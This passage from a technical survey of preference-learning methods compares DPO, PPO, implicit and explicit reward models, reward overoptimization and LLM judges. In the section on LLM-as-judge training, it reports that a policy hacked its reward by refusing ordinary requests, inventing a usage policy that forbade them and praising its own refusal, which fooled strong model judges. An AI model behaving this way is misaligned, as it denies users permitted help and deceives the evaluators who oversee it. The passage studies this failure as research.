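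The same inequality implies that a correct ranking can survive an increase in the loss. If the reference model favors the chosen response by 10 nats and $\beta = 0.1$, the policy ranks the pair correctly until the loss on that pair exceeds 1.313, nearly twice its starting value.

Even if training reaches the optimal policy, that policy can misrank some pairs. If 60% of raters prefer the chosen response, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ raises its log-probability relative to the rejected response by $\log(0.6/0.4)/0.1$, or about 4 nats. If the chosen response starts 10 nats behind, at least 73% of raters must prefer it for the optimal policy to rank the pair correctly. IPO, the variant with a squared loss, instead has a fixed target gain, which is 5 nats at $\beta = 0.1$. A policy with zero IPO loss therefore still misranks any pair in which the chosen response started more than 5 nats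 behind.

### What happened during training

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF to see how often rankings change in practice. Each model went through SFT and then DPO, with three random seeds. The two smaller models trained for five epochs and Llama 2 for one. They tracked 1,000 of the training pairs and grouped them by whether the reference model and the current policy each ranked them correctly.

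In the Pythia run described in most detail, the loss kept falling and the reward margin kept growing for every group except the pairs whose ranking went from right to wrong. When the validation loss was lowest, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially ranked wrong. Most of the improvement came from wider margins on pairs it already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy rose substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit. The pairs that were hardest to flip according to the loss inequality were much longer than the easy ones, and the easy ones tended to have a chosen response that was clearly better than the rejected one.

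The rankings stayed wrong because training stopped early, which was the right choice judging by the validation loss. Poor generalization can't explain the errors, because these are training pairs. The limit on the optimal correction can't explain them either, because HH-RLHF has one preference label per pair, and pushing the loss on such data toward zero would eventually rank every training pair correctly.

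The reference model's part in this can be tested by changing the loss. Yuan and colleagues ignore the reference model on exactly the pairs it ranks wrongly. With $\Delta_\theta$ for the policy's log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ for the same difference under the reference model, their method, HyPO, minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_\theta - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{ref}}))\big)$$

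With HyPO, a pair's loss stays above 0.693 until the policy ranks it correctly, so a misranked pair can no longer have a low loss, as it could with DPO. Starting from the same fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, with $\beta = 0.01$ and otherwise identical settings, the model trained with DPO ranked 55.9% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly, and the model trained with HyPO ranked 60.4% correctly.

The gain is real but modest for a change that removes the suspected cause. About 40% of pairs were still ranked incorrectly, so the reference term can't be the only cause. Premature satisfaction is mild at $\beta = 0.01$ anyway, as the table shows. Some of the pairs counted as errors may also be mislabeled. Yuan and colleagues concede that when a label is wrong and the reference model ranks the pair correctly, HyPO pushes harder toward the wrong ranking than DPO does.

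### Ranking accuracy and reward accuracy

Ranking responses by the policy's own probabilities may be the wrong test, because DPO trains the implicit reward, which compares those probabilities with the reference model's. A policy can learn a preference without yet reversing the reference model's ranking. *RM-Bench* (2024), a test of reward models, scored four DPO models, trained on different preference datasets, with and without their reference model. They ranked between 44.6% and 54.4% of pairs correctly without it and between 57.5% and 62.1% with it, and each model gained at least six points. *RewardBench* (2024), a similar test, also found clearly lower scores for ten DPO models when it left out the reference model.

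So the models had learned something that ranking accuracy doesn't measure, though 62% is modest. The next section covers how well the implicit reward does on new data.

Wills and colleagues give this reply a firmer theoretical basis. They define *contextual preference accuracy* (CPA) as how often the policy favors the preferred response over the other one more than the reference model does. A pair whose probability ratio hasn't changed counts as half, so an untrained policy scores 50%. CPA is close to reward accuracy, but it counts all the verdicts judges would give instead of one label per pair. If judges split 60 to 40 on every pair, the best possible CPA is 60%.

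If the DPO loss is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest loss that any predictor could reach, CPA is within $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ of its maximum. An excess loss of 0.01 therefore lowers CPA by at most 14 percentage points, and an excess of 0.0001 by at most 1.4. No such bound can hold for ranking accuracy. For the pair whose preferred response starts 10 nats behind and is favored by 60% of raters, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ has the lowest possible loss and the highest possible CPA but still ranks the two responses wrongly.

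CPA is a better measure than ranking accuracy of whether DPO achieved its training objective, but it is less useful for judging the resulting model. Wills and colleagues acknowledge that CPA can improve while both responses lose probability, and they do not report the CPA of any trained model. Chen and colleagues had anticipated the general objection to ranking accuracy. They argued that it is the more practical measure because people sample from the policy itself, not from its ratio to the reference model.

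### Length, style and the newer measurements

Length also lowers the measure, because it compares total log-probabilities. A 100-token response with a probability of 0.9 per token has a log-probability of −10.5, while a 50-token response at 0.85 per token has −8.1, so the longer response ranks lower even though its tokens are more probable. Chosen responses are usually longer than rejected ones, which is why scores on AlpacaFarm fall below 50%.

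Length normalization brings those scores back to 53% or 54%, so length explains why they were below chance but little of the remaining shortfall. There is also less reason to care about the normalized score, because models don't sample from length-normalized probabilities. *SimPO* (2024) takes the opposite view and uses the average log-probability in its training objective, without a reference model. It argues that training on total log-probabilities would force the model to inflate the probabilities of long responses whenever the chosen one is longer.

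The choice between totals and averages may also explain why the newest measurements disagree. Yuan and colleagues scored UltraFeedback's training pairs by total probability and found that a SimPO-trained Llama-3-8B still favored the rejected response in about 45% of them. *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025), which introduces a method that adapts the target margin to each pair, reports a ranking accuracy of 78.1% for SimPO on the same base model and dataset. For DPO, it reports 64.7% with that model and up to 82.2% with others, on prompts and response sources seen in training. The paper defines ranking accuracy by total probability but then treats SimPO's length-normalized score as equivalent, which the example above shows is wrong. If the reported figures all use normalized scores, they are not comparable with the 55.9% that Yuan and colleagues found for DPO.

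The score also depends on which pairs are compared. DPO scored higher on new prompts (76.2% to 87.3%) than on familiar ones in all four setups that Deng, Feng and Lei tested, probably because the new-prompt test compared the best and worst of several responses, which are easier to tell apart.

Their results on RM-Bench show what the rankings track. The benchmark varies the style of the two responses independently of which is right:

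| Model after DPO | Right answer has the better style | Same style | Right answer has the worse style | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Base | 89.8% | 58.7% | 18.7% | 55.8% |
| Llama3-8B-Base | 91.6% | 57.4% | 15.0% | 54.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 91.3% | 55.5% | 12.9% | 53.2% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 89.6% | 55.4% | 15.1% | 53.4% |

Although their average accuracy is near chance, these models favor the better-styled response about nine times in ten. When style is equal, they only slightly prefer the correct response. SimPO and AMaPO did somewhat better when style favored the wrong response, with accuracies of 15.9% to 25.4%, still far below chance.

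Both of these newer studies measured ranking accuracy on Mistral-7B or Llama 3 models, released in 2023 and 2024. There appear to be no comparable figures for models released in 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether today's larger models, or models trained with several rounds of fresh on-policy data, rank their preference pairs more accurately.

### Does better ranking make better responses?

How a model ranks two given texts may be a poor guide to the responses it generates, which are what users see. Suppose the chosen response has a log-probability of −100 and the rejected one −110. The model ranks the pair correctly, by a factor of 22,000, but would produce the chosen response about once in $10^{43}$ attempts. A model could learn to rank every pair correctly and still write badly, and Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

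"Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings" compared ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model ranks the preferred response above the rejected one, with win rate, the share of prompts on which a GPT-4 judge prefers the model's response to a baseline's. The study sampled 500 responses to training prompts from successive checkpoints of Pythia 2.8B. Early in DPO training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Once the weights had moved far enough from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. The loss on test data was still improving, so ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the divergence.

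A second experiment multiplied the reference model's term in the DPO loss by a factor $\gamma$, with nine training runs at values from 0 (no reference model) to 2, where 1 is ordinary DPO. The two measures moved in the same direction when $\gamma$ was 1.25 or more, but not reliably below that. The suggested explanation is that pushing the margin too far damages writing abilities that the model acquired in pretraining. This is plausible and fits the harm from displacement described earlier, but the experiment did not test it directly and used only one small model and one dataset.

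Ranking accuracy looks more useful when methods are compared with each other. In the controlled test by Yuan and colleagues, HyPO improved ranking accuracy and raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 24.3% to 28.8%. Adding an SFT term to DPO barely changed ranking accuracy (56.3%, against 55.9%) and raised the win rate to 26.1%. But better ranking doesn't always come with a higher win rate. In tests by Deng, Feng and Lei on Mistral-7B-Base, a DPO variant called α-DPO scored higher than SimPO on RM-Bench (58.4% against 56.5%) but lower on AlpacaEval 2 (17.2% against 21.5%).

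Ranking accuracy is therefore useful mainly as a diagnostic. A low score is good evidence that training has left the reference model's ranking largely unchanged, but the model may still have learned something and may still write well. Raising the score seems to improve responses while the policy stays near its starting point, but can make them worse once the policy moves further away.

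## How reliable are reward models and DPO's implicit reward?

Trained reward models and DPO's implicit reward both make many ranking errors, especially on responses unlike their training data. The implicit reward is usually less accurate than a trained reward model when the wording changes, but it has been more accurate when the subject changes. Training a policy against a learned reward for long enough can make the policy worse while its reward keeps rising, and DPO shows the same decline without a separate reward model. Benchmark accuracy only weakly predicts how good the resulting policy will be, partly because it doesn't measure how far apart the scores are.

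### The implicit reward against a trained reward model

In theory, the implicit reward can replace a trained reward model, because every reward has an equivalent in the DPO form. Iterative DPO trains a policy, samples new responses from it, uses a reward to choose the better and worse ones, and runs DPO again on those pairs. Some developers use the implicit reward to make that choice.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit reward models and DPO's implicit reward from the same three models (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B) on the same preference dataset. They then tested both on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. On the held-out pairs, the explicit reward model was more accurate in 52% of comparisons, which is practically a tie. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in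 over 90% of comparisons, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

These seemingly small differences affected the policy when the rewards were used to label new data. DPO raised Gemma-2B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 5.9% to 10.1%. Two further rounds raised it to 13.9% with labels from an explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward.

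### Why the implicit reward is sensitive to wording

The gap is odd because the two rewards are similar. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) compared them using the same starting model, data and Bradley–Terry loss, so only the formula for the score differed. The explicit reward is $u \cdot h_{x,y}$, where $h_{x,y}$ is the model's hidden embedding after it has read the whole response and $u$ is a trained vector. The implicit reward is $\beta$ times DPO's log-ratio.

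Razin, Lin and colleagues proved that an implicit reward model can learn to recognize correct answers without learning to generate them. One explanation in earlier work was that it had the harder task of learning both, because its score is based on the probability of generating the answer. But an implicit reward can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every wrong one even if the policy's total probability of answering correctly grows by a factor of no more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model generates a correct answer once in $10^{20}$ attempts, the trained policy's implicit reward could rank every correct answer above every wrong one while the policy still generates a correct answer less than once in $10^{15}$ attempts.

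They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. These are easy to check but hard to find. After training on pairs of valid and invalid routes, Pythia-1B's implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model. The same policy never generated a valid route.

Razin, Lin and colleagues' explanation is that the implicit reward depends more on the particular tokens in a response. Suppose that the hidden embeddings are fixed, and that a training pair has "Yes" as the chosen response and "No" as the rejected one. One training step on the explicit reward changes the score of a new response with embedding $\bar h$ in proportion to $\bar h \cdot (h_w - h_l)$, where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses. "Sure" probably has an embedding close to that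 of "Yes", so its score rises too. A step on the implicit reward changes only the token vectors for "Yes" and "No". The log-probability gap between "Sure" and "Never" therefore keeps its starting value, and their implicit rewards remain equal however long training lasts. The researchers proved that under these conditions the implicit reward has exactly 50% accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens.

With longer responses, the implicit reward can do worse than chance. If two words fit equally well at the same point, making one more likely takes probability from the other, so a paraphrase of a chosen response can lose reward. In one experiment, researchers wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained four small models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of reward ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models' accuracy stayed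 at 100%, while the implicit rewards' accuracy fell to about 2%.

With only eight responses to learn from, a model has little reason to look beyond their wording, so this is an extreme test. More realistic tests used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on either UltraFeedback's chat preferences or RewardMATH's mathematics solutions:

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
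|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The mathematics results fit the explanation well, since the implicit reward's accuracy fell to near chance on solutions from another source. The chat results fit less well. Rewording the responses narrowed the gap from 10.6 points to 6.3, but the gap should have widened if the implicit reward relied more on wording. Razin, Lin and colleagues reply that held-out chat responses already differ in wording from the training data. That is reasonable, but it makes the explanation harder to test. They also don't explain why the implicit reward did better on mathematics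 and code after chat training. This result limits how far the 2024 finding applies, since that finding came mainly from chat, question answering and summarization.

### What happens when a policy optimizes an imperfect reward

An explicit reward model is more accurate than DPO's implicit reward in many settings, but training against it moves the policy toward whatever it scores highly, including responses it overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. They used its labels on 100,000 comparisons to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps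 the one with the highest score.

The proxy reward kept rising, while the true reward rose, peaked and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized and initial policies, and the true reward starts at zero, the curves were approximately

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. For illustration, take $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$ for best-of-$n$. The true reward peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 responses. Picking the best of 22,000 brings it back down to 0.75. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it went on to predict the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

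Simple random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in true reward. If the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, then responses that score two points above average are, on average, only one point better. More optimization therefore improves the policy by half as much as it raises the proxy score, but never makes the policy worse. The fall requires either a different kind of noise or systematic errors, such as a tendency to overrate unusual responses.

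Larger proxies and more comparisons led to a higher true reward, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the peak grows with the square root of $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. In their model, the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A dataset of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ responses and carries no information about the rest, so the most it can offer is the best of those $2M$. The resulting limit on the gain in true reward is

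$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the policy's KL from its starting point and $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the part of the limit set by the data by only 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this over the same range of dataset sizes, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and much smaller proxies. For the smallest proxy, their formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ without the square root and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. The results are better evidence of steeply diminishing returns than of the exact formula, although the square root fit better for the larger proxies. The experiments used best-of-$n$ and reweighted sampled responses rather than training a policy. The theory limits only the height of the peak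 and doesn't explain the decline after it.

### The same decline in DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO also has this problem, even though it doesn't use a reward model to score the policy's new responses. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$ and three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC, a hinge loss that reaches zero once the margin is wide enough. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the ones in the dataset.

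As the policy moved away from the reference model, its win rate rose and then fell. Runs with a weak constraint often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model's win rate fell almost immediately, while the largest model's fell little or not at all under IPO. The PPO formula from the 2022 study fit the win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about equally well.

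Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues attribute the decline in win rates to a loss that constrains the policy too little. This agrees with the analysis of displacement, in which policies that favor very different responses can have the same loss. Win rates rose and then fell as the chosen responses lost probability, so they were highest after some probability had already been lost. Bias toward longer responses was part of the problem, but correcting for length did not stop the decline.

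The study also compared the accuracy of the implicit reward with the policy's win rate. The two had little or no correlation for DPO and SLiC. They were weakly correlated for IPO, but only because larger models did better on both measures. A more accurate implicit reward is useful for labeling new training pairs, as in the iterative experiment by Lin and colleagues, but it is a poor predictor of how well the policy writes.

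### Accurate reward models can be slow teachers

A reward model also affects how quickly a policy improves. Reinforcement learning depends on differences between the scores of the policy's responses, so its updates are tiny if all the likely responses to a prompt have nearly the same score. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure the spread as *reward variance*, the variance of the scores of responses sampled from the policy. They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

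$$\big(\text{average reward variance at the start}\big)^{-1/3}$$

A thousandfold reduction in variance thus makes this minimum time ten times as long. The result applies to both the true reward and the reward used in training. It assumes exact gradients and very small steps. It does not cover GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which enlarges small differences.

Even a perfectly accurate reward model can have low variance, if it gives almost equal scores to all the responses that the policy is likely to write. To test the effect, Razin, Wang and colleagues used an existing reward model as the true reward and trained five others on its labels. The training pairs came in different proportions from the policy, a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, and from the UltraFeedback dataset. The researchers also compressed the scores of the true reward without changing their order,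 which produced a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance. These are some of the rewards they compared, all normalized to the same scale:

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mix | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
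| True reward with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The policy was trained with RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses sampled for the same prompt. The compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models even raised the true reward more than training on the true reward directly. This advantage disappeared with longer training, because the true reward leveled off sooner under a proxy and sometimes fell.

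After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses, and 0.94 with a measure combining the two. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but slow. The negative correlation with accuracy therefore may not hold in general, but the experiment clearly shows that perfect accuracy isn't enough.

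The Bradley–Terry loss can make little use of people's ratings of how much better one response is than another. Developers have therefore added margins and weights by hand, such as a three-point margin for "significantly better" responses. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that no model of human judgment justifies these numbers.

### Do benchmark scores predict better policies?

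Reward-model benchmarks mostly measure accuracy on a fixed set of pairs, so they don't measure reward variance. They also tend to use responses from models other than the policy. In the table above, the reward model trained only on UltraFeedback responses was the most accurate of the trained models on that dataset and the least accurate on the policy's own responses. Razin, Wang and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern worked poorly for training policies and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy earns a higher reward without improving.

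They also tried four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, on several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies. The reward model that raised the true reward most differed between policies, and it was not always the most accurate one. Low accuracy still mattered. The model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every policy and raised its own reward the most, but that gain did not carry over to the true reward. Four reward models are too few to estimate how well RewardBench predicts results in general, but these results show that no single ranking suits every policy.

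Accuracy matters more for some uses than others. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because the choice of response depends only on the order of the scores.

Language models that act as judges have similar problems. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b as the true judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. Some of these smaller judges gave a score directly, and others reasoned first. They measured each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b (on a scale where 100 is perfect), then used the judge's scores as the reward for training policies with GRPO.

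| Judge used for training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written grading criteria | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without examples from gpt-oss-120b | 86.0 | Failed to reach high scores |
| 4B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b's examples | 85.9 | Kept rising |
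| 8B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b's examples | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Policies trained against the judge with the highest agreement hacked the reward, while those trained against the judge with the lowest agreement did not, at least in gpt-oss-120b's evaluation. Agreement on fixed examples was therefore a poor predictor of what happened in training.

The rising scores in the last two rows don't show that the policies improved either. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 outputs of a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had learned to deceive judges. In every output, it refused an ordinary request, invented a usage policy that forbade the request, and added a note praising its own refusal. This strategy also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge for the Arena-Hard benchmark, where the policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.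 A high score from a strong model judge therefore doesn't establish that a policy is good, and other results that rest on such judges also call for caution.

These runs had no KL penalty by default, so Liu and colleagues tested whether adding one would help. They trained Llama-3.1-8B against the 14B judge without reasoning, using KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Every policy hacked the reward, as measured by gpt-oss-120b's scores. Gao and colleagues had similarly found that a KL penalty in PPO acted like early stopping and did not improve the true reward at a given distance from the initial policy, though they warned that this could depend on the training settings.

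The theory doesn't imply that a small penalty would prevent this, because it limits the optimal policy's KL only to the gain in reward divided by the penalty weight $\beta$. A gain of five points on the judge's scale would allow a KL of 50 nats at a weight of 0.1 and 5,000 nats at 0.001. These numbers are rough because GRPO rescales the rewards and averages the penalty over tokens. A large enough weight would stop the hacking by holding the policy near its starting point, but it would also prevent most of the improvement. The sweep covered one judge and one policy, so it doesn't rule out a useful weight in other settings.

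## Does PPO outperform DPO?

Well-tuned PPO usually beats DPO when DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, but in ordinary chat training its lead is small and sometimes disappears. Much of the lead seems to come from the data rather than the loss. PPO samples new responses from the model throughout training, and DPO roughly matches other reinforcement learning methods when it does the same.

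### The first comparisons

The original DPO paper found that DPO outperformed PPO both in the film-review experiment and when training a 6-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the dataset's own about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's, although the researchers had done little to tune DPO's $\beta$. The film-review pairs came from the reference model, and later work suggests that such data suit DPO well.

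In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued that PPO outperforms DPO. They noted that DPO led on academic benchmarks while the best-known commercial chatbots used PPO, and suspected that academic PPO runs were poorly tuned. They also argued that DPO has a weakness that tuning can't remove.

### Three responses and one pair

The argument starts from a proof that any policy RLHF can reach, using a reward model that fits the preference data, also minimizes the DPO loss. The reverse is false. Xu and colleagues show this with three possible responses and a dataset that contains a single pair, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$:

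| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimizes the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Let $a$ and $b$ be the policy's probabilities for $y_1$ and $y_2$. The reference probabilities are equal, so they cancel, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

This is zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a$ is positive. The probability of $y_3$ doesn't appear, so a policy that answers $y_3$ 90% of the time and $y_1$ otherwise has as low a loss as one that always answers $y_1$. PPO can't end at the policy that mostly answers $y_3$, because the reference model never produces $y_3$, and giving it any probability would make the KL penalty infinite.

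The example depends on the reference model giving $y_3$ a probability of exactly zero. A language model gives every response a nonzero probability, and the DPO derivation assumes this. Suppose the reference model gives $y_3$ a probability of 0.001 and splits the rest equally between the other two responses. Suppose also that $\beta = 0.1$ and that the reward model, which has no data on $y_3$, scores it one point above $y_1$. The RLHF optimum then gives $y_3$ about 98% of the probability. A KL penalty discourages responses that are unlikely under the reference model, but a large enough error in the reward model can outweigh it.

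The two methods still train differently. If $y_3$ becomes common, PPO samples it, and the reward model and KL penalty then apply to it. Offline DPO, which trains on a fixed dataset, never evaluates $y_3$. Xu and colleagues saw this in a synthetic test with eight prompts and eight responses. Both DPO and the reward model overrated some responses missing from the data. DPO raised the probability of some of them from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO's KL penalty kept them unlikely.

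### How much the data must cover

*The Importance of Online Data* turns this weakness into a theorem about data coverage. If $\mu$ is the distribution that produced the responses in the data, coverage means that some finite number $C$ satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \le C$$

for every prompt and response. Offline methods such as DPO need this to hold for every possible policy $\pi$. RLHF needs it only for policies within a certain KL of the reference model, because its penalty, estimated on the policy's own samples, keeps the policy in that region. In the three-response example, $\mu(y_3)$ is zero and no finite $C$ exists.

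The condition for DPO is extremely hard to meet. One possible policy always gives the same 100-token response. If each of those tokens had a probability of 0.9 under $\mu$, $C$ would have to be at least about 38,000, and a page of gibberish would require a far larger $C$. No real dataset meets the condition with a usefully small $C$, yet DPO often works. The theorem therefore describes the worst case and doesn't predict the size of the gap in practice.

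The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reads more into the theorem, taking it to predict that DPO does better when data are diverse and PPO does better when exploration matters. Only the prediction about PPO has some support. Broad data coverage gives both DPO and RLHF a guarantee, so that guarantee is no reason to expect DPO to do better.

### What tuning did for PPO

Xu and colleagues found three settings that mattered for PPO. Advantage normalization rescales the training signals in each batch to a common mean and spread. Larger batches make each update less noisy. The third setting slowly updates the reference model using a moving average of the policy's weights, so that the KL penalty doesn't tie the policy to its starting point.

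The table shows their effect on Code Llama 34B, trained to solve programming problems from the APPS dataset. Each score is the share of problems that the model solved with at least one of five programs. Each PPO row adds one setting to the row above it.

| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
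| PPO, basic settings | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| + advantage normalization | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + larger batches | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| + moving reference model | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

A researcher who tried PPO with only the basic settings would have concluded that DPO was far better. Even tuned PPO didn't help every model. The 7-billion-parameter Code Llama solved slightly fewer introductory problems after PPO (29.4%) than after SFT alone (30.0%).

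On CodeContests, a harder set of programming problems, the 34B model's pass rate was 15.2% after SFT and 22.4% after PPO. After DPO it was zero, and the model wrote many meaningless code snippets. Iterative DPO reached 3.2%.

These are the largest gaps in the dispute, but they come from training on program correctness rather than human preferences. PPO received a reward of 10 whenever a program passed every test, and it sampled new programs throughout training. On APPS, iterative DPO learned from five programs per problem, and when all five failed, the researchers used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response. On CodeContests, the pairs for plain DPO came entirely from the dataset. The two methods therefore differed in where their programs came from as well as in their losses.

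The dialogue results are closer to how RLHF is usually used. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF and scored its responses with a reward model they had not used in training. PPO scored 0.718 and DPO scored 0.611. Tuning explains little of this gap, since PPO with basic settings already scored 0.706. Iterative DPO scored 0.678, closing over 60% of the gap. GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses to DPO's by 42% to 30%, with the rest tied, and to iterative DPO's by 36% to 28%.

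Their safety experiment shows how strongly DPO depends on its data. Starting from a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on general instructions, PPO produced safe responses 99.5% of the time and DPO only 55.4%. Fine-tuning the model on safe responses before DPO raised DPO's rate to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and also removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%. But that last step made the model much less helpful, because it had learned helpfulness from those pairs. Four rounds of iterative DPO reached 99.9% safety, but the responses were still less helpful than PPO's.

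### The same data for both methods

Ivison and colleagues (2024) compared PPO and DPO using the same preference data. PPO scored higher by 1.3 points in reasoning, 2.9 in coding and 2.3 in safety, but lower by 2.5 in truthfulness. PPO's advantage is real but modest, and whether it matters depends on which skills a developer values. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites the study as showing that DPO can match PPO with good data, which overstates DPO's result. The survey's claim that data matter more than the algorithm is better supported. It reports an improvement of 8% from better preference data and 2.5% from switching to PPO.

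*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented training recipe for Llama 3.1 models, found that DPO's average score was slightly higher than PPO's. The developers trained a reward model on one of their DPO datasets, then ran PPO on the same prompts with several KL weights and learning-rate warm-ups. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about fourteen times as much machine time.

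This comparison was controlled but not neutral. The developers trained the reward model only once and didn't try to improve it. They had done most of their preference experiments with DPO and chosen data according to how well DPO performed with it. Those experiments showed that DPO improved when the data included responses from the model about to be trained, so DPO could get some of the benefit of on-policy data without sampling during training. The developers say that more computation or tuning could well have raised PPO's score.

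An earlier trial in *Tulu 3* shows how easily tuning can hide a difference of this size. All runs used UltraFeedback and started from a model with an average score of 55.7:

| Method | Settings tried | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 and 55.5 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

PPO and DPO scored within a point of each other, while the scores of length-normalized DPO varied by more than ten points across runs. Training length-normalized DPO for one epoch instead of three, with everything else fixed, raised its score from 53.4 to 57.3. The developers adopted length-normalized DPO, but they had also tested it the most times, which gave it more chances to score well.

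### Why new samples might help

PPO and DPO differ in too many ways for a direct comparison to identify the cause of a performance gap. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, therefore used one loss, IPO, and changed only the source of the responses. The offline version trained on a fixed dataset. The online version sampled pairs from the current policy and labeled them with a preference model trained on the same dataset. An 11-billion-parameter model, used in place of human judges, supplied the dataset's labels.

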